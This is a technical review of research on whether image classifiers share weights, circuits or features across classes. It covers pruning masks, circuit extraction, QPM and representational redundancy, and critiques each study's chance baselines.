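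In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, accuracy on the missing class fell by almost 100%. Each of the ten classes therefore depended heavily on weights that the other nine could do without.

The mistakes show some of what classes share. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against a blue background. Removing the weights specific to cats improved the recognition of dogs, and vice versa.

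The result does not rule out a core. A weight that both cats and dogs need stays on in every mask, because at least one of the two classes is always present, and so does a weight that all ten classes need. The test therefore separates weights that one class needs from weights that several need, but it cannot distinguish a pool shared by some classes from a core shared by all ten.

Training the mask on pictures that leave out a class may also exaggerate how exclusive the weights are. Without cats in the pictures, "cat" is always a wrong answer, so switching off evidence for cats can improve the mask's score. Training might then remove a weight that helps a lot with cats, even if it also helps a little with dogs. Exclusivity also depends on how the network was trained. The small network used dropout, which switches off random parts during training, and performance on the missing classes fell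 much less without dropout.

### Circuits for a class

Żukowska and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind in modern vision transformers. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the two kinds of component in a transformer layer. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so researchers can change what one component receives from another without changing anything else.

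They find a circuit in four steps:

1. They take 128 photographs of the class that the network recognises correctly. They make a copy of each in which an image generator has painted over the object with plausible background.
2. They run the network on both versions and record what every component adds to the total.
3. For one connection, they replace the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the painted-over copy. If the score for the class barely changes, the replacement becomes permanent.
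4. They move on to the next connection, keeping all earlier replacements in place. The connections that still carry their original signals at the end are the circuit.

A circuit is *faithful* if the network performs nearly as well when only the circuit carries information about the object. The researchers select connections by their effect on the class's score but test faithfulness by classification accuracy. They set the cut-offs so that circuits keep over 80% of the original performance. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections preserved nearly perfect accuracy.

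Replacing a signal disrupts the network less than setting it to zero, because the network still receives a signal that a real picture might produce. But it counts a connection as important only if the connection's signal depends on whether the object is present. A connection that carries the same information either way, such as the colour of the grass, is left out of the circuit even if the network always uses it.

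However, the method could find a kind of core that rankings by class cannot, such as a connection that responds to any solid object and raises the scores of all classes equally. Painting out the object removes that response, and the method selects connections using the class's own score rather than its lead over other classes, so the connection should appear in every circuit.

Żukowska and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare circuits in OpenCLIP, a CLIP-type model. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped much more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench (a fish). The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles and had little in common with animal circuits.

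They give neither a chance level nor the number of connections common to all classes, but a rough chance level is easy to calculate. In a network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, the types of connection they list add up to about 2,000. Two random circuits with 10% of the connections each would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. Among ten such circuits, about three connections would appear in five or more, and almost certainly none would appear in all ten. Even a few connections common to all ten classes would therefore be notable, but they wouldn't necessarily reflect shared visual content. Every circuit has to carry information from the picture to the final scores, and some connections near either end may be hard to avoid.

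One experiment suggests that unrelated classes share connections. The researchers extracted a circuit for telling apart each pair of classes in a set of ten, which includes tench, churches, chain saws and parachutes. For every pair, most of the connections in that circuit also appeared in the individual circuits for both classes.

But the test was generous, because a connection counted as having "appeared" for a class if it was found in any of 20 runs. A connection with only a 10% chance of entering the circuit on each run has an 88% chance of appearing at least once. The sharing could equally come from a pool of connections that classes draw on in different combinations or from a core that every class uses. Counting how many classes use each connection would distinguish the two.

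#### Twenty circuits for the same class

Across repeated runs with different photographs of the same class, 34.5% of the connections (presumably of those found at least once) appeared in at least 90% of the circuits. The rest appeared less consistently, especially those that start from attention heads. Agreement between circuits kept rising as the number of photographs increased from 8 to 128, so some of the variation comes from limited data.

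The connections found in all 20 runs for a class still differed between classes, and dog breeds still shared more of them with each other than with other classes. The greater overlap between related classes is therefore not just noise from single runs.

Requiring a connection to appear in all 20 runs is too strict for finding a core, though, because even a connection with a 95% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all 20 only 36% of the time. A threshold such as 90% of the runs for each class would be fairer.

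#### Testing weapon circuits

The researchers also tested whether circuits for related classes have similar functions. They gave OpenCLIP harmless pictures and a choice of captions, some with danger-related words added. It ranked an altered caption too highly for 11.7% of the pictures. They then suppressed weapon-related activity along the connections of one weapon circuit at a time.

| Circuit used | Errors with the circuit | Errors with random connections |
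|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | – |
| Assault rifle | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| Revolver | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Rifle | 4.9% | 8.8% |

The three circuits had nearly the same effect, as one would expect if they share the parts that matter. The experiment did not compare them with the circuit for an unrelated class, such as corgis, so it does not show that the effect is specific to weapons.

### Subnetworks trained for each class

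*Routing the Lottery* (2026) creates class-specific parts during training rather than looking for them in a finished network. For each class, it starts from the same random weights, trains the network to tell that class from the others, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values, and repeats until a chosen share of the weights is gone. The remaining weights are the subnetwork for that class. The method then trains all the subnetworks together, and any weight that two of them keep has the same value in both.

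For the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the Jaccard index between the subnetworks for different classes averaged about 0.86 in shallow layers and 0.31 in deep ones. In deep layers, it was 0.33 to 0.36 for related animals, such as cats and dogs, and 0.27 to 0.31 for unrelated classes. The researchers conclude that all classes share the early layers and that later layers reflect the meaning of the categories.

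The paper gives no chance level, and the contrast between shallow and deep layers could largely reflect how many weights remain in each. Random subnetworks that kept 92% of the weights in shallow layers and 47% in deep ones would produce the same two averages. The paper fixes the share of weights removed from the whole network but does not state how many remained in each layer for this comparison. The differences between pairs of classes within deep layers are harder to explain this way, but they are small.

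The parameter counts are more informative. The network has about 126,000 weights that the method can remove. The next table compares the number of weights that the ten subnetworks collectively use with the number expected if each subnetwork were random.

| Share of weights removed | Weights per subnetwork | Used by at least one of ten, if random | Used by at least one of ten, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
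| 25% | 94,000 | 126,000 | 103,000 |
| 50% | 63,000 | 126,000 | 72,000 |
| 75% | 31,000 | 119,000 | 38,000 |

In the last row, ten subnetworks of 31,000 weights each use only 38,000 distinct weights in total. Any two therefore share at least 24,000 weights, and the average weight in use belongs to about eight of the ten subnetworks. At least 14,000 weights belong to eight or more, compared with about 50 expected by chance. If "nearly all" means eight out of ten, these classes have a large common core of weights.

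However, the core may have little to do with what the classes look like. All ten subnetworks start from the same random weights, and the method removes the smallest weights. A weight that starts close to zero is therefore likely to be removed for every class, whatever the pictures show. The training pictures also overlap, because each subnetwork is trained to reject examples of other classes. A better estimate of chance overlap would come from subnetworks trained from the same starting weights on arbitrary groups of pictures. If those overlapped just as much, the core would be a product of the method.

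The share of weights removed also affects the measured overlap between classes. When more than 70% to 80% of weights were removed, overlap between the CIFAR-10 subnetworks rose sharply as their accuracy fell, and the researchers attribute this to the loss of specialised weights. Highly compressed subnetworks can therefore appear to share a core just because they no longer work well.

Learned masks have a similar problem, although they don't fix the number of weights in advance. Csordás and colleagues warn that too weak a penalty leaves unnecessary weights switched on, which makes tasks appear to share more than they do. Too strong a penalty removes weights a task needs. A network that is too small for its task also reuses more weights, so the same two classes could overlap heavily in a small network and much less in a large one.

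### Duplicate and backup parts

Low overlap between two sets of parts does not prove that they do different things. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One set of weights could have handled both, but the masks for the two additions shared few weights. A simple feedforward network had learned addition separately for each pair of inputs. When the researchers removed all the weights in the mask for the first addition, the network still got 94% of the second additions right but only 20% of the first.

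The method can detect sharing. When the researchers edited a network by hand so that both additions used the same middle layers, the masks overlapped almost completely in those layers. A vision network could still learn separate eye detectors for cats and dogs.

Duplicates can also act as backups. In a further test, the researchers removed only the middle-layer weights in the mask for one addition, and accuracy on that addition stayed at around 90%. They suggested that the network contains several subnetworks that can each perform the addition, but could not explain why accuracy stayed high only when the first and last layers were intact.

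Removal tests therefore share a weakness with supervised pruning. A unit with a backup looks unimportant when removed alone, even if every class relies on it. Circuit extraction might keep the original unit for one class and its backup for another.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites earlier work showing that damaging one part at a time can give a misleading picture of what each part does. Even a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms only the first task and damage to another harms only the second, can be misleading. Removing several parts together is a better test because it can disable both a unit and its backup. But a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and far more larger groups, so researchers can test only a sample.

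## Classifiers built on a small shared pool of features

In a trained network, it is hard to tell a shared pool of features from a common core, or either one from chance overlap. Some researchers have instead built classifiers in which all classes must use the same few features. With 50 features for up to 1,000 classes, these classifiers come within two percentage points of an ordinary network's accuracy. A small shared pool can therefore be enough, but this does not show that ordinary networks rely on one. The shared features also often combine detectors for unrelated things.

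### Early object detectors

Object detectors used to work on one class at a time. A car detector scanned the picture and decided, at each position, between "car" and "background", and a mug detector did the same with its own features. Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2004), in *Sharing features*, trained the detectors together so that they could use the same features. Each feature measures how well a small fragment of a training picture matches the new picture near a given position. At each step, the method chooses one new feature and the group of classes that will share it, picking the combination that most reduces the total error.

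On artificial data with nine classes, the shared detectors needed 17 simple threshold rules, while separate detectors needed 63 to perform equally well. *Sharing visual features for multiclass and multiview object detection* (2007), a longer account of the work, covers 21 kinds of real object, including keyboards, mugs and stop signs. With separate detectors, the number of features needed for a fixed performance grew in proportion to the number of classes. With sharing, it grew roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of classes added about the same number of features.

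Sharing also changed the features. A detector trained only on one traffic sign mostly used pieces of that sign. When it was trained jointly with 20 other detectors, it used simpler arrangements of edges that also occur in other objects. Such features are weaker evidence for any single class, so each class needs more of them, but the total number across all classes is smaller.

Torralba and colleagues illustrate feature sharing with the characters "R", "b" and "3". "R" and "b" share a vertical line, "R" and "3" share a curve at the top right, and "b" and "3" share a curve at the bottom right. Every pair has a part in common, but no part occurs in all three, so the characters share a pool of features without having a common core.

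Their method can also produce a core set of features that all classes share. In an artificial example, all three classes shared three of the eight features. A feature can help every class because each detector also has to separate its class from the background. For the 21 real objects, the features ranged from generic ones that many classes shared to specific ones that very few used.

### How QPM assigns features to classes

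The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) of Norrenbrock and colleagues applies the idea of a shared pool to a modern network. It starts from ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features in its penultimate layer, and proceeds in four steps:

1. The researchers train the network on all the classes in the usual way, with an extra term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the picture. For ImageNet they skip this step and use an existing network.
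2. For every feature and every class, they calculate the correlation between the feature's value and the label, which is 1 for pictures of that class and 0 for all others.
3. An optimisation program selects 50 features and gives each class exactly five of them, making the sum of the correlations as large as possible. A penalty discourages it from selecting features that correlate with the same classes, and a small bonus favours features that respond to a limited area of the picture. No two classes may have the same five features.
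4. The researchers discard the other 1,998 features, fix the assignment and continue training the rest of the network, so that the 50 features adapt to their classes.

For 200 bird species, the program makes 200 × 5 = 1,000 assignments, so each of the 50 features is assigned to 20 species on average. Two random sets of five features would share 0.5 features on average, for an expected Dice coefficient of 0.1, and 58% of random pairs would share none.

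The design largely fixes the average overlap, regardless of what the network has learned. If exactly 20 species use each of the 50 features, then 190 pairs of species share each feature, which makes 9,500 instances of sharing in total. Spread over all 19,900 pairs, that is an average of 0.48 shared features per pair and a Dice coefficient of 0.095. Uneven use of the features can only raise this average. The informative part of the result is therefore which species share features.

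The design also makes a core unlikely, since a feature in every class's set could not help separate the classes. A feature in all sets but one could be useful, and Norrenbrock and colleagues give an example. If every bird species but one had a black beak, QPM might assign a black-beak feature to all the black-beaked species, because it cannot count a feature as evidence against a class. But this would use up one of the five places in almost every set.

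### Accuracy with 50 features

The next table compares QPM with the unrestricted ResNet-50. The last row comes from a version that gives each class ten of the 50 features instead of five.

| | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 200 | 196 | 1,000 |
| Average classes per feature, with five per class | 20 | 19.6 | 100 |
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
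| Accuracy of QPM, five per class | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy of QPM, ten per class | 85.7% | 92.1% | 74.5% |

On cars, the loss is only 0.3 points with five features per class and disappears with ten. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that using more than 50 features in total barely improved accuracy.

In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) built the same kind of classifier on DINOv2. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained a small network, called an adapter, to turn its output into new features. With 50 features and five per class, accuracy was 88.3% on birds and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's own 768 features. A version with 40 features and four per class did as well as the one with 50.

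The linear classifier had no adapter, so the comparison with it is not entirely fair. A better comparison is with the same adapter before the researchers restricted it, when every class could use all 512 of its features. That version reached 78.1% on birds, ten points below the restricted one. The gain can't be attributed to sharing alone, because the restricted version also had further training with a penalty on scattered activity in the feature maps, and accuracy rose considerably as the researchers strengthened this penalty.

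The adapter seems to have constructed much of the shared pool of features, rather than just selecting it from DINOv2's output. Adding layers to the adapter made no measurable difference when every class could use all the features, but it improved accuracy greatly when each class had only five. If DINOv2's output already contained a suitable pool, a shallow adapter should have been enough to pick it out.

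### Which classes share features

To test whether similar birds share more features, Norrenbrock and colleagues used human descriptions of the 200 species, which cover 312 attributes such as a red eye. They took the 25 pairs of species with the most similar descriptions, summed the model's similarity scores for these pairs and divided by the sum of the description similarities. For two sets of five features, the model's similarity score is the number of features they share divided by five, which is also their Dice coefficient.

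The ratio was 0.479. The similarity between two descriptions can't exceed 1, so these pairs shared at most 2.4 features on average, compared with 0.5 for random pairs. The actual figure is probably close to 2.4, because the descriptions of such pairs are nearly identical. The similarity is 0.97 for the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird, for example.

The program assigns features using correlations from the original network, and none of its rules requires similar classes to share features. The high overlap between similar species therefore suggests that they already tended to activate the same features before the restriction.

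ImageNet has no such descriptions, so the researchers used CLIP to compare the class names. The ratio was 0.345 for QPM and 0.179 for the unrestricted network. But CLIP measures the similarity of these names poorly. For example, it scores "hog" and "tank" as more similar than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman".

The sets for two similar classes can differ in a single feature. In one model, the Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird share four features, and only a feature for the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye separates them. When the eye is not visible, the model can mistake a Bronzed Cowbird for a Shiny one. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar case in DINO-QPM, where Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird share four of five features and a feature for the beak helps to tell them apart. Less similar classes can also share features. In a QPM trained on ImageNet, the set for the black and tan coonhound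 contains the head features of both the Rottweiler and the Doberman, plus a neck feature that is also used for pandas or bears.

### Shared features that mix several concepts

Two classes can use the same feature without having anything visible in common, because the feature may detect one thing in the first class and something else in the second. For example, when Norrenbrock and colleagues looked only at the two cowbirds, the red-eye feature's value was higher by almost four times its average in pictures where people had marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, the feature was much less sensitive to red eyes, because it also responds to other things in less similar birds.

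Such mixing hardly lowers accuracy. If a feature responds to red eyes in cowbirds and to something else in gulls, a picture of a cowbird also raises the score for gulls. But the other four gull features will usually be low, so the gull score stays well below the cowbird score.

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, measured how common this is. For each feature, they collected the correctly classified training pictures from its classes. They recorded how much of each filter's map in earlier layers was above zero, compressed this record into one number per picture, and looked for clusters among the numbers. They chose the number of clusters using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones, and treated each cluster as a separate concept.

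| | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts per feature, on average | 2.58 | 2.38 | 4.93 |
| Concepts in all 50 features | 129 | 119 | 247 |
| Classes per concept, at least | 7.8 | 8.2 | 20 |

The last two rows follow from the first. The number of classes per concept is a minimum because a class can belong to more than one concept within the same feature. For example, one feature has a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows, and the Parakeet Auklet belongs to both. If these counts are right, classes still share a great deal after features are split into concepts, but the pool of concepts is two to five times larger than the pool of features, and each concept serves far fewer classes than each feature does.

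The clearest evidence of mixing comes from a model trained on the birds and the cars together. Many of its features served both, although birds and cars should have almost nothing in common except colour, which varies widely within each type of car. When two classes shared a feature, they were both birds or both cars only 62% of the time on average, not much more than the 50% expected if sharing were unrelated to whether a class was a bird or a car. After the researchers split the features, no concept contained both a bird and a car.

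The counts for birds alone are less certain. The clusters depend on activity across the whole picture, and the compression favours differences between classes. A feature that detected only red eyes might split in two because red-eyed birds differ in other ways, such as body shape.

The researchers mainly test whether splitting the features improves *prediction sets*, which are lists of candidate classes that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate. At a rate of 88%, splitting reduced the average size of these lists on ImageNet by about a third. On birds, however, a much simpler split, which grouped each feature's classes by their similarity in the original network, improved the lists almost as much. Both methods lower the scores of classes that are unlike the predicted one, which could shorten the lists even if each feature had only one meaning.

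This problem affects any count of overlap. For example, if one feature detects both gulls' heads and car wheels, a recurrence count treats it as shared between bird and car classes, although they have only the feature's index in common.

### Designs that keep classes apart

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) also limits the number of features per class, but it allows classes to share features without forcing them to. The network matches each patch of a picture to one of many learned *prototypes*, such as a particular kind of wing. A class's score is a weighted sum of the prototypes present. No weight is negative, and training pushes most weights to zero.

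In tests by Norrenbrock and colleagues, PIP-Net used 731 prototypes for the 200 bird species, with about 12 per species, so each prototype was used for 3.3 species on average. The species that activated a prototype most accounted for 24% of its activity on average, compared with 3% for a QPM feature. For cars, the figures were 37% and 3.5%. Some prototypes responded almost exclusively to a single class.

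Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features. If each class can use only a few features but the total is large, a feature that recognises one whole class is an efficient choice. With fewer features than classes, there aren't enough for each class to have its own. PIP-Net was also less accurate than QPM, at 82.0% on birds and 86.5% on cars, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this to show that sharing improves accuracy.

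Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, trained networks in a way that discouraged classes from sharing filters. They gave each filter in the last convolutional layer a *gate* for every class, a number between 0 and 1, and used a penalty to keep most gates close to zero. In some rounds of training, they multiplied each filter's output by its gate for the picture's class, so only the filters belonging to that class could contribute. They left the gates out in the other rounds and when testing the network.

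On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, each of the 64 filters had an open gate for exactly one class after training. Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% after ordinary training. On ImageNet, complete separation was impossible because the network had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes. The gates for each filter added up to about 1.6, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%.

This loss of about two points on ImageNet is nearly the same as QPM's, although QPM uses each feature for 100 classes on average. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of ResNet. But if a network can adapt to either arrangement with a similar loss of accuracy, high accuracy under one arrangement is not evidence that ordinary training produces that arrangement.

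### Whether ordinary networks already have such a pool

One comparison in the QPM study tests this more directly. Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted a sparse classifier to the existing features of an ordinary ResNet-50, with an average of five features per class but no limit on the total number used. If the network already relied on a small pool, the classifier should have reused the same features across classes.

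| | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used, out of 2,048 | 809 | 807 | 1,627 |
| Expected if each class chose five at random | 792 | 780 | 1,870 |
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |

The second row is calculated from the numbers of classes and features. On birds and cars, the selected features were spread at least as widely as they would be under random selection. On ImageNet, classes shared features somewhat more than chance predicts, but together they still used most of the layer's features. This is weak evidence against a small pool, because when several features are similar, a sparse fit may keep a different one for each class. The low accuracy also shows that five existing features per class leave out much of what the network uses.

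How a network is trained can matter as much as its design. PyTorch offers two trained versions of ResNet-50 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the newer version, a sparse classifier reached 66% accuracy using an average of 1.1 features per class, which means that many of its features must nearly identify a single class. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose the older version for QPM because its features were less class-specific. Their results show how well a shared pool can work when training starts from a favourable network, and an overlap figure from one ResNet-50 may not hold for another.

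## Whether different feature sets carry the same information

Networks store information redundantly, so two feature sets with no unit in common may still describe pictures in nearly the same way. Counting shared features would miss this similarity, even with better sampling or a better estimate of chance overlap.

Suppose a layer has four units, and units 3 and 4 are near-copies of units 1 and 2. The table shows their values for four pictures.

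| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Duck | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Boat | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Car | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If a procedure selects units 1 and 2 for animals and units 3 and 4 for vehicles, the Dice coefficient between the two sets is zero. But the distance between the dog and the boat is 9.2 when measured with the animal units and 9.4 with the vehicle units, and the other five distances also agree to within 4%.

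A count can also overstate how much information two sets share. The set of units 1 and 3 has a Dice coefficient of 0.5 with the animal set, but it carries almost none of the information in unit 2. The boat and the car are 2.9 apart in this set, compared with 5.4 in the animal set.

Overlap measures that count correlated features as matches would detect near-copies, but they can miss units that are mixtures of several others. Another approach is to compare how the sets represent the same pictures, regardless of which units they contain.

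### Describing 50,000 photographs with each set

Bavaresco and colleagues did this with the sets they had pruned from VGG. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network, none of them used for pruning, and kept only the values of the units in one category's set. Repeating this for each set gave six descriptions of the same photographs, which they compared in three ways.

The first comparison uses each feature set's *first principal component*, the weighted sum of its units that varies most from photograph to photograph. This sum gives each photograph a score. If the scores from two sets correlate strongly, the sets have nearly the same main direction of variation.

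| | Transportation | Fruits | Furniture | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.46 | 0.69 | −0.62 | 0.63 |
| Transportation | | 0.14 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Fruits | | | −0.51 | 0.90 |
| Furniture | | | | −0.44 |

Fruits and vegetables have the highest correlation, 0.90, and also share the most units. For other pairs, the number of shared units predicts the correlation poorly. Animals and fruits have a correlation of 0.69, but their Dice coefficient is only 0.20, close to chance. The mixed set shares more units with transportation than with fruits, but its correlation is 0.13 with transportation and 0.81 with fruits.

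Bavaresco and colleagues describe the correlations with furniture as low and negative, and count them as evidence of a different subspace. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because multiplying all its weights by −1 gives an equally valid component. The software they used sets the sign so that the most extreme score is positive, which means a single unusual photograph can determine it.

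Reversing the sign of the furniture component makes every correlation in the table and with the mixed set positive. Furniture then has an average correlation of 0.47 with the other four categories, while transportation has the lowest average, at 0.27.

The total activity of each set, which does have a meaningful sign, suggests what the common direction might be. Straight-lined, man-made objects activated the furniture units most and the fruit and animal units least. Both kinds of set may therefore track the difference between natural and man-made things, with the furniture units responding more to man-made things and the fruit and animal units more to natural ones.

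Two sets can capture the same subspace and still have weakly correlated first components, because the first component also depends on how many copies of each signal a set contains. In the four-unit example, units 1, 2 and 3 contain the same two signals as units 1, 2 and 4, but the first set has two copies of one signal and the second has two copies of the other. If the signals are independent and have equal variance, each set's first component follows its duplicated signal, so the correlation between the first components is about zero.

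#### Partial least squares and clustering

*Partial least squares* uses more than the first component. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each set so that the two sums vary together as much as possible, then finds further pairs of sums in what remains. Bavaresco and colleagues used between 5 and 30 pairs. Agreement was strong for animals, the mixed set, and fruits and vegetables, but low for furniture even with 30 pairs.

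This method allows negative weights, so arbitrary signs cannot explain the furniture result. The furniture set probably shares one broad direction with the other sets but little of the finer variation.

Units that belong to both sets can inflate the agreement. The researchers avoided a related method, canonical correlation analysis, because it would match each of these units with itself. Partial least squares reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The animal and fruit sets share about 150 units, so a stricter test would remove these from both sets and compare the rest.

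The third comparison clusters the photographs separately using each feature set. The *Rand index* is the proportion of pairs of photographs that are either together in both clusterings or apart in both. An adjusted version is zero for chance agreement and one for identical clusterings. The fruit and vegetable sets again produced very similar clusterings, while the agreement between the furniture set and the others was no better than chance.

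Clustering is a coarse test. The researchers chose the number of clusters separately for each set, from two to ten, and clusterings can't match perfectly if those numbers differ. With so few clusters for photographs of 1,000 classes, a small change in emphasis could also move a cluster boundary and reassign thousands of pictures.

### Distances between new pictures

In their second experiment, Bavaresco and colleagues took the four feature sets they had pruned for each category, two from high-similarity ratings and two from low-similarity ratings, and applied them to new pictures of the same category. They then compared the sets' *representational geometry*, the pattern of similarities among all pairs of pictures.

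The new pictures were 398 animals, 58 fruits, 56 pieces of furniture and 58 vegetables. The animal pictures came from ImageNet, one for each of its animal classes. The others came from THINGS, a collection of object photographs, and included the most and least typical picture of each kind of object. For each feature set, the researchers calculated the similarity of every pair of pictures, then correlated these similarities between feature sets.

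Four feature sets form six pairs, and in two of these pairs both sets were selected with the same kind of rating. Those two pairs agreed best in all four categories. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 15 for one category and about 1 in 50,000 for four independent categories.

Pruning therefore selects for something systematic, and its effect carries over to pictures not used in the selection. But sets selected with the same kind of rating also share many more units. Some of their better agreement must come from these shared units, so the experiment cannot show how similar the information is in the units they don't share.

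The experiment also compares feature sets only within a category. The paper does not report applying the animal and furniture sets to the same new pictures, which would test whether categories share a geometry.

### What random sets would score

Bavaresco and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons with random sets of units of the same sizes, which is the main gap in all of them. The adjusted Rand index corrects for the agreement expected if the photographs were assigned to clusters at random, but it does not estimate how similar the clusterings from two random sets of units would be.

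Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) provide the best available substitute in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They picked random units from a network's penultimate layer, trained a new linear classifier on those units alone, and tested it on a different collection of photographs. The table shows the share of units they needed to reach 90% of the whole layer's accuracy.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
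|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Different random picks gave very similar results, so the useful information was not concentrated in a few units. Nanda and colleagues call this *diffused redundancy*. It is especially high in VGG-16, where about 200 random units were enough for CIFAR-10 and about 820 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Most of the pruned category sets fall between these sizes. The objection to counting shared units is therefore most serious for VGG networks, the family that the pruning evidence comes from.

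Nanda and colleagues also compared pairs of random sets directly, using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is 1 when two sets give the same pattern of similarities among pictures, apart from overall scale. Two random sets that each contained 20% of ResNet-50's units scored about 0.8. The expected Dice coefficient for such a pair is 0.2, roughly the same as for most pairs of pruned sets.

If random sets from VGG are at least as similar, their first principal components probably also correlate strongly. The correlation of 0.14 between transportation and fruits would then be well below the level for random sets. This would strengthen the conclusion of Bavaresco and colleagues, because pruning would have selected sets that emphasise different information even though they share close to a chance number of units. But the correlation of 0.90 between fruits and vegetables might be no higher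 than for random sets. This is an inference from a different network and a different measure, and running the original comparisons on random sets would be an easy check.

#### Information that is present and information that dominates

Two feature sets can contain the same information even if a signal varies widely in one and only slightly in the other. A newly trained classifier can still use the signal that varies slightly by giving it a large weight, but distances, clusters and first principal components depend mostly on the signals that vary most.

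This probably explains how the furniture set can be so distinctive even though Tarigopula and colleagues found that VGG keeps most of its accuracy on 1,000 classes with that set alone. The sets seem to differ mainly in how strongly each piece of information affects the distances between pictures.

#### Limits of redundancy

Despite this redundancy, not all random sets are equivalent. When Nanda and colleagues kept too few units, accuracy fell mostly on a few classes. A set can therefore lack information about particular classes even when its average accuracy is nearly normal. The width of the layer also matters. In a ResNet-50 trained with only eight units in its penultimate layer, over 90% of them were needed to come close to full accuracy.

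The redundancy also seems to involve more than near-copies of units. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on correlations between units, and it had almost no effect on the redundancy. A unit may be hard to predict from any single other unit but easy to predict from a combination of many. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) measures this kind of redundancy by training two models to predict a unit's activity from the others, one using a weighted sum and the other a small neural network.

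How much information filters share may also depend on the layer's depth. Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel Redundancy and Overlap in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-wise NNK Graphs*, studied a small network with 16 filters in each convolutional layer. For each picture, they used each filter alone to find the most similar pictures, then counted how many of these two filters had in common. The overlap was high in the early layers and lowest in the last convolutional layer. If larger networks follow the same pattern, counts of shared filters are more trustworthy in late convolutional layers than in early ones.

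Later work has found redundancy in other settings. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) divided the features in a trained network's intermediate layers into separate subspaces, many of which were enough on their own to predict the right answer. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar result for language. Keeping a random selection of the numbers in a text's embedding worked about as well as keeping the first ones or shortening the embedding with more sophisticated methods.

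*Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) found that some directions in the embeddings of CLIP-type models contain only noise, and that removing them did not affect the classification of ImageNet photographs. Removing the same number of random directions usually lowered accuracy, and the drop was large for one version of CLIP. This is a stricter test than that of Nanda and colleagues because the models classified pictures without any retraining. The results suggest that a model can work without many of its directions, but that it matters which ones are removed.

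### The case for shared dimensions

If units are redundant, it may be better to check whether categories share *dimensions*, each a weighted sum of many units. A few dozen dimensions can summarise much of the similarity among thousands of objects, whether measured in a network or judged by people. This is the best evidence that categories have more in common than counts of shared units indicate.

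Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, derived such dimensions from choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They used 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 kinds of object. They simulated 20 million choices for VGG-16 by finding the two pictures with the most similar activity in the penultimate layer and choosing the third. They looked for a small set of dimensions that predicted the choices. No object could have a negative value on any dimension, and most values had to be close to zero.

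The network needed 70 dimensions and people needed 68. The network's 70 captured 84% of the variation in how similar it represented pictures as being. Some concerned meaning, such as whether an object is food-related, and others concerned appearance, such as "round", "green" or "stringy". Even if each kind of object had a high value on only one dimension, the average dimension would have high values for 26 kinds. Different kinds of object therefore share dimensions. Because each dimension draws on many units, someone counting individual units could easily miss this sharing.

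The pool is not tiny, though, since it took 40 of the network's dimensions to reach 95% of the match with human similarities. The network's version also differs from the human one. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The human dimension for animals was high for every animal, but the network's closest equivalent was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh.

Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) obtained even smaller numbers in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*. They learned weighted sums of a ResNet-18's 512 features to predict about 511,000 human decisions about which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a picture belongs to. Prediction accuracy levelled off after eight sums.

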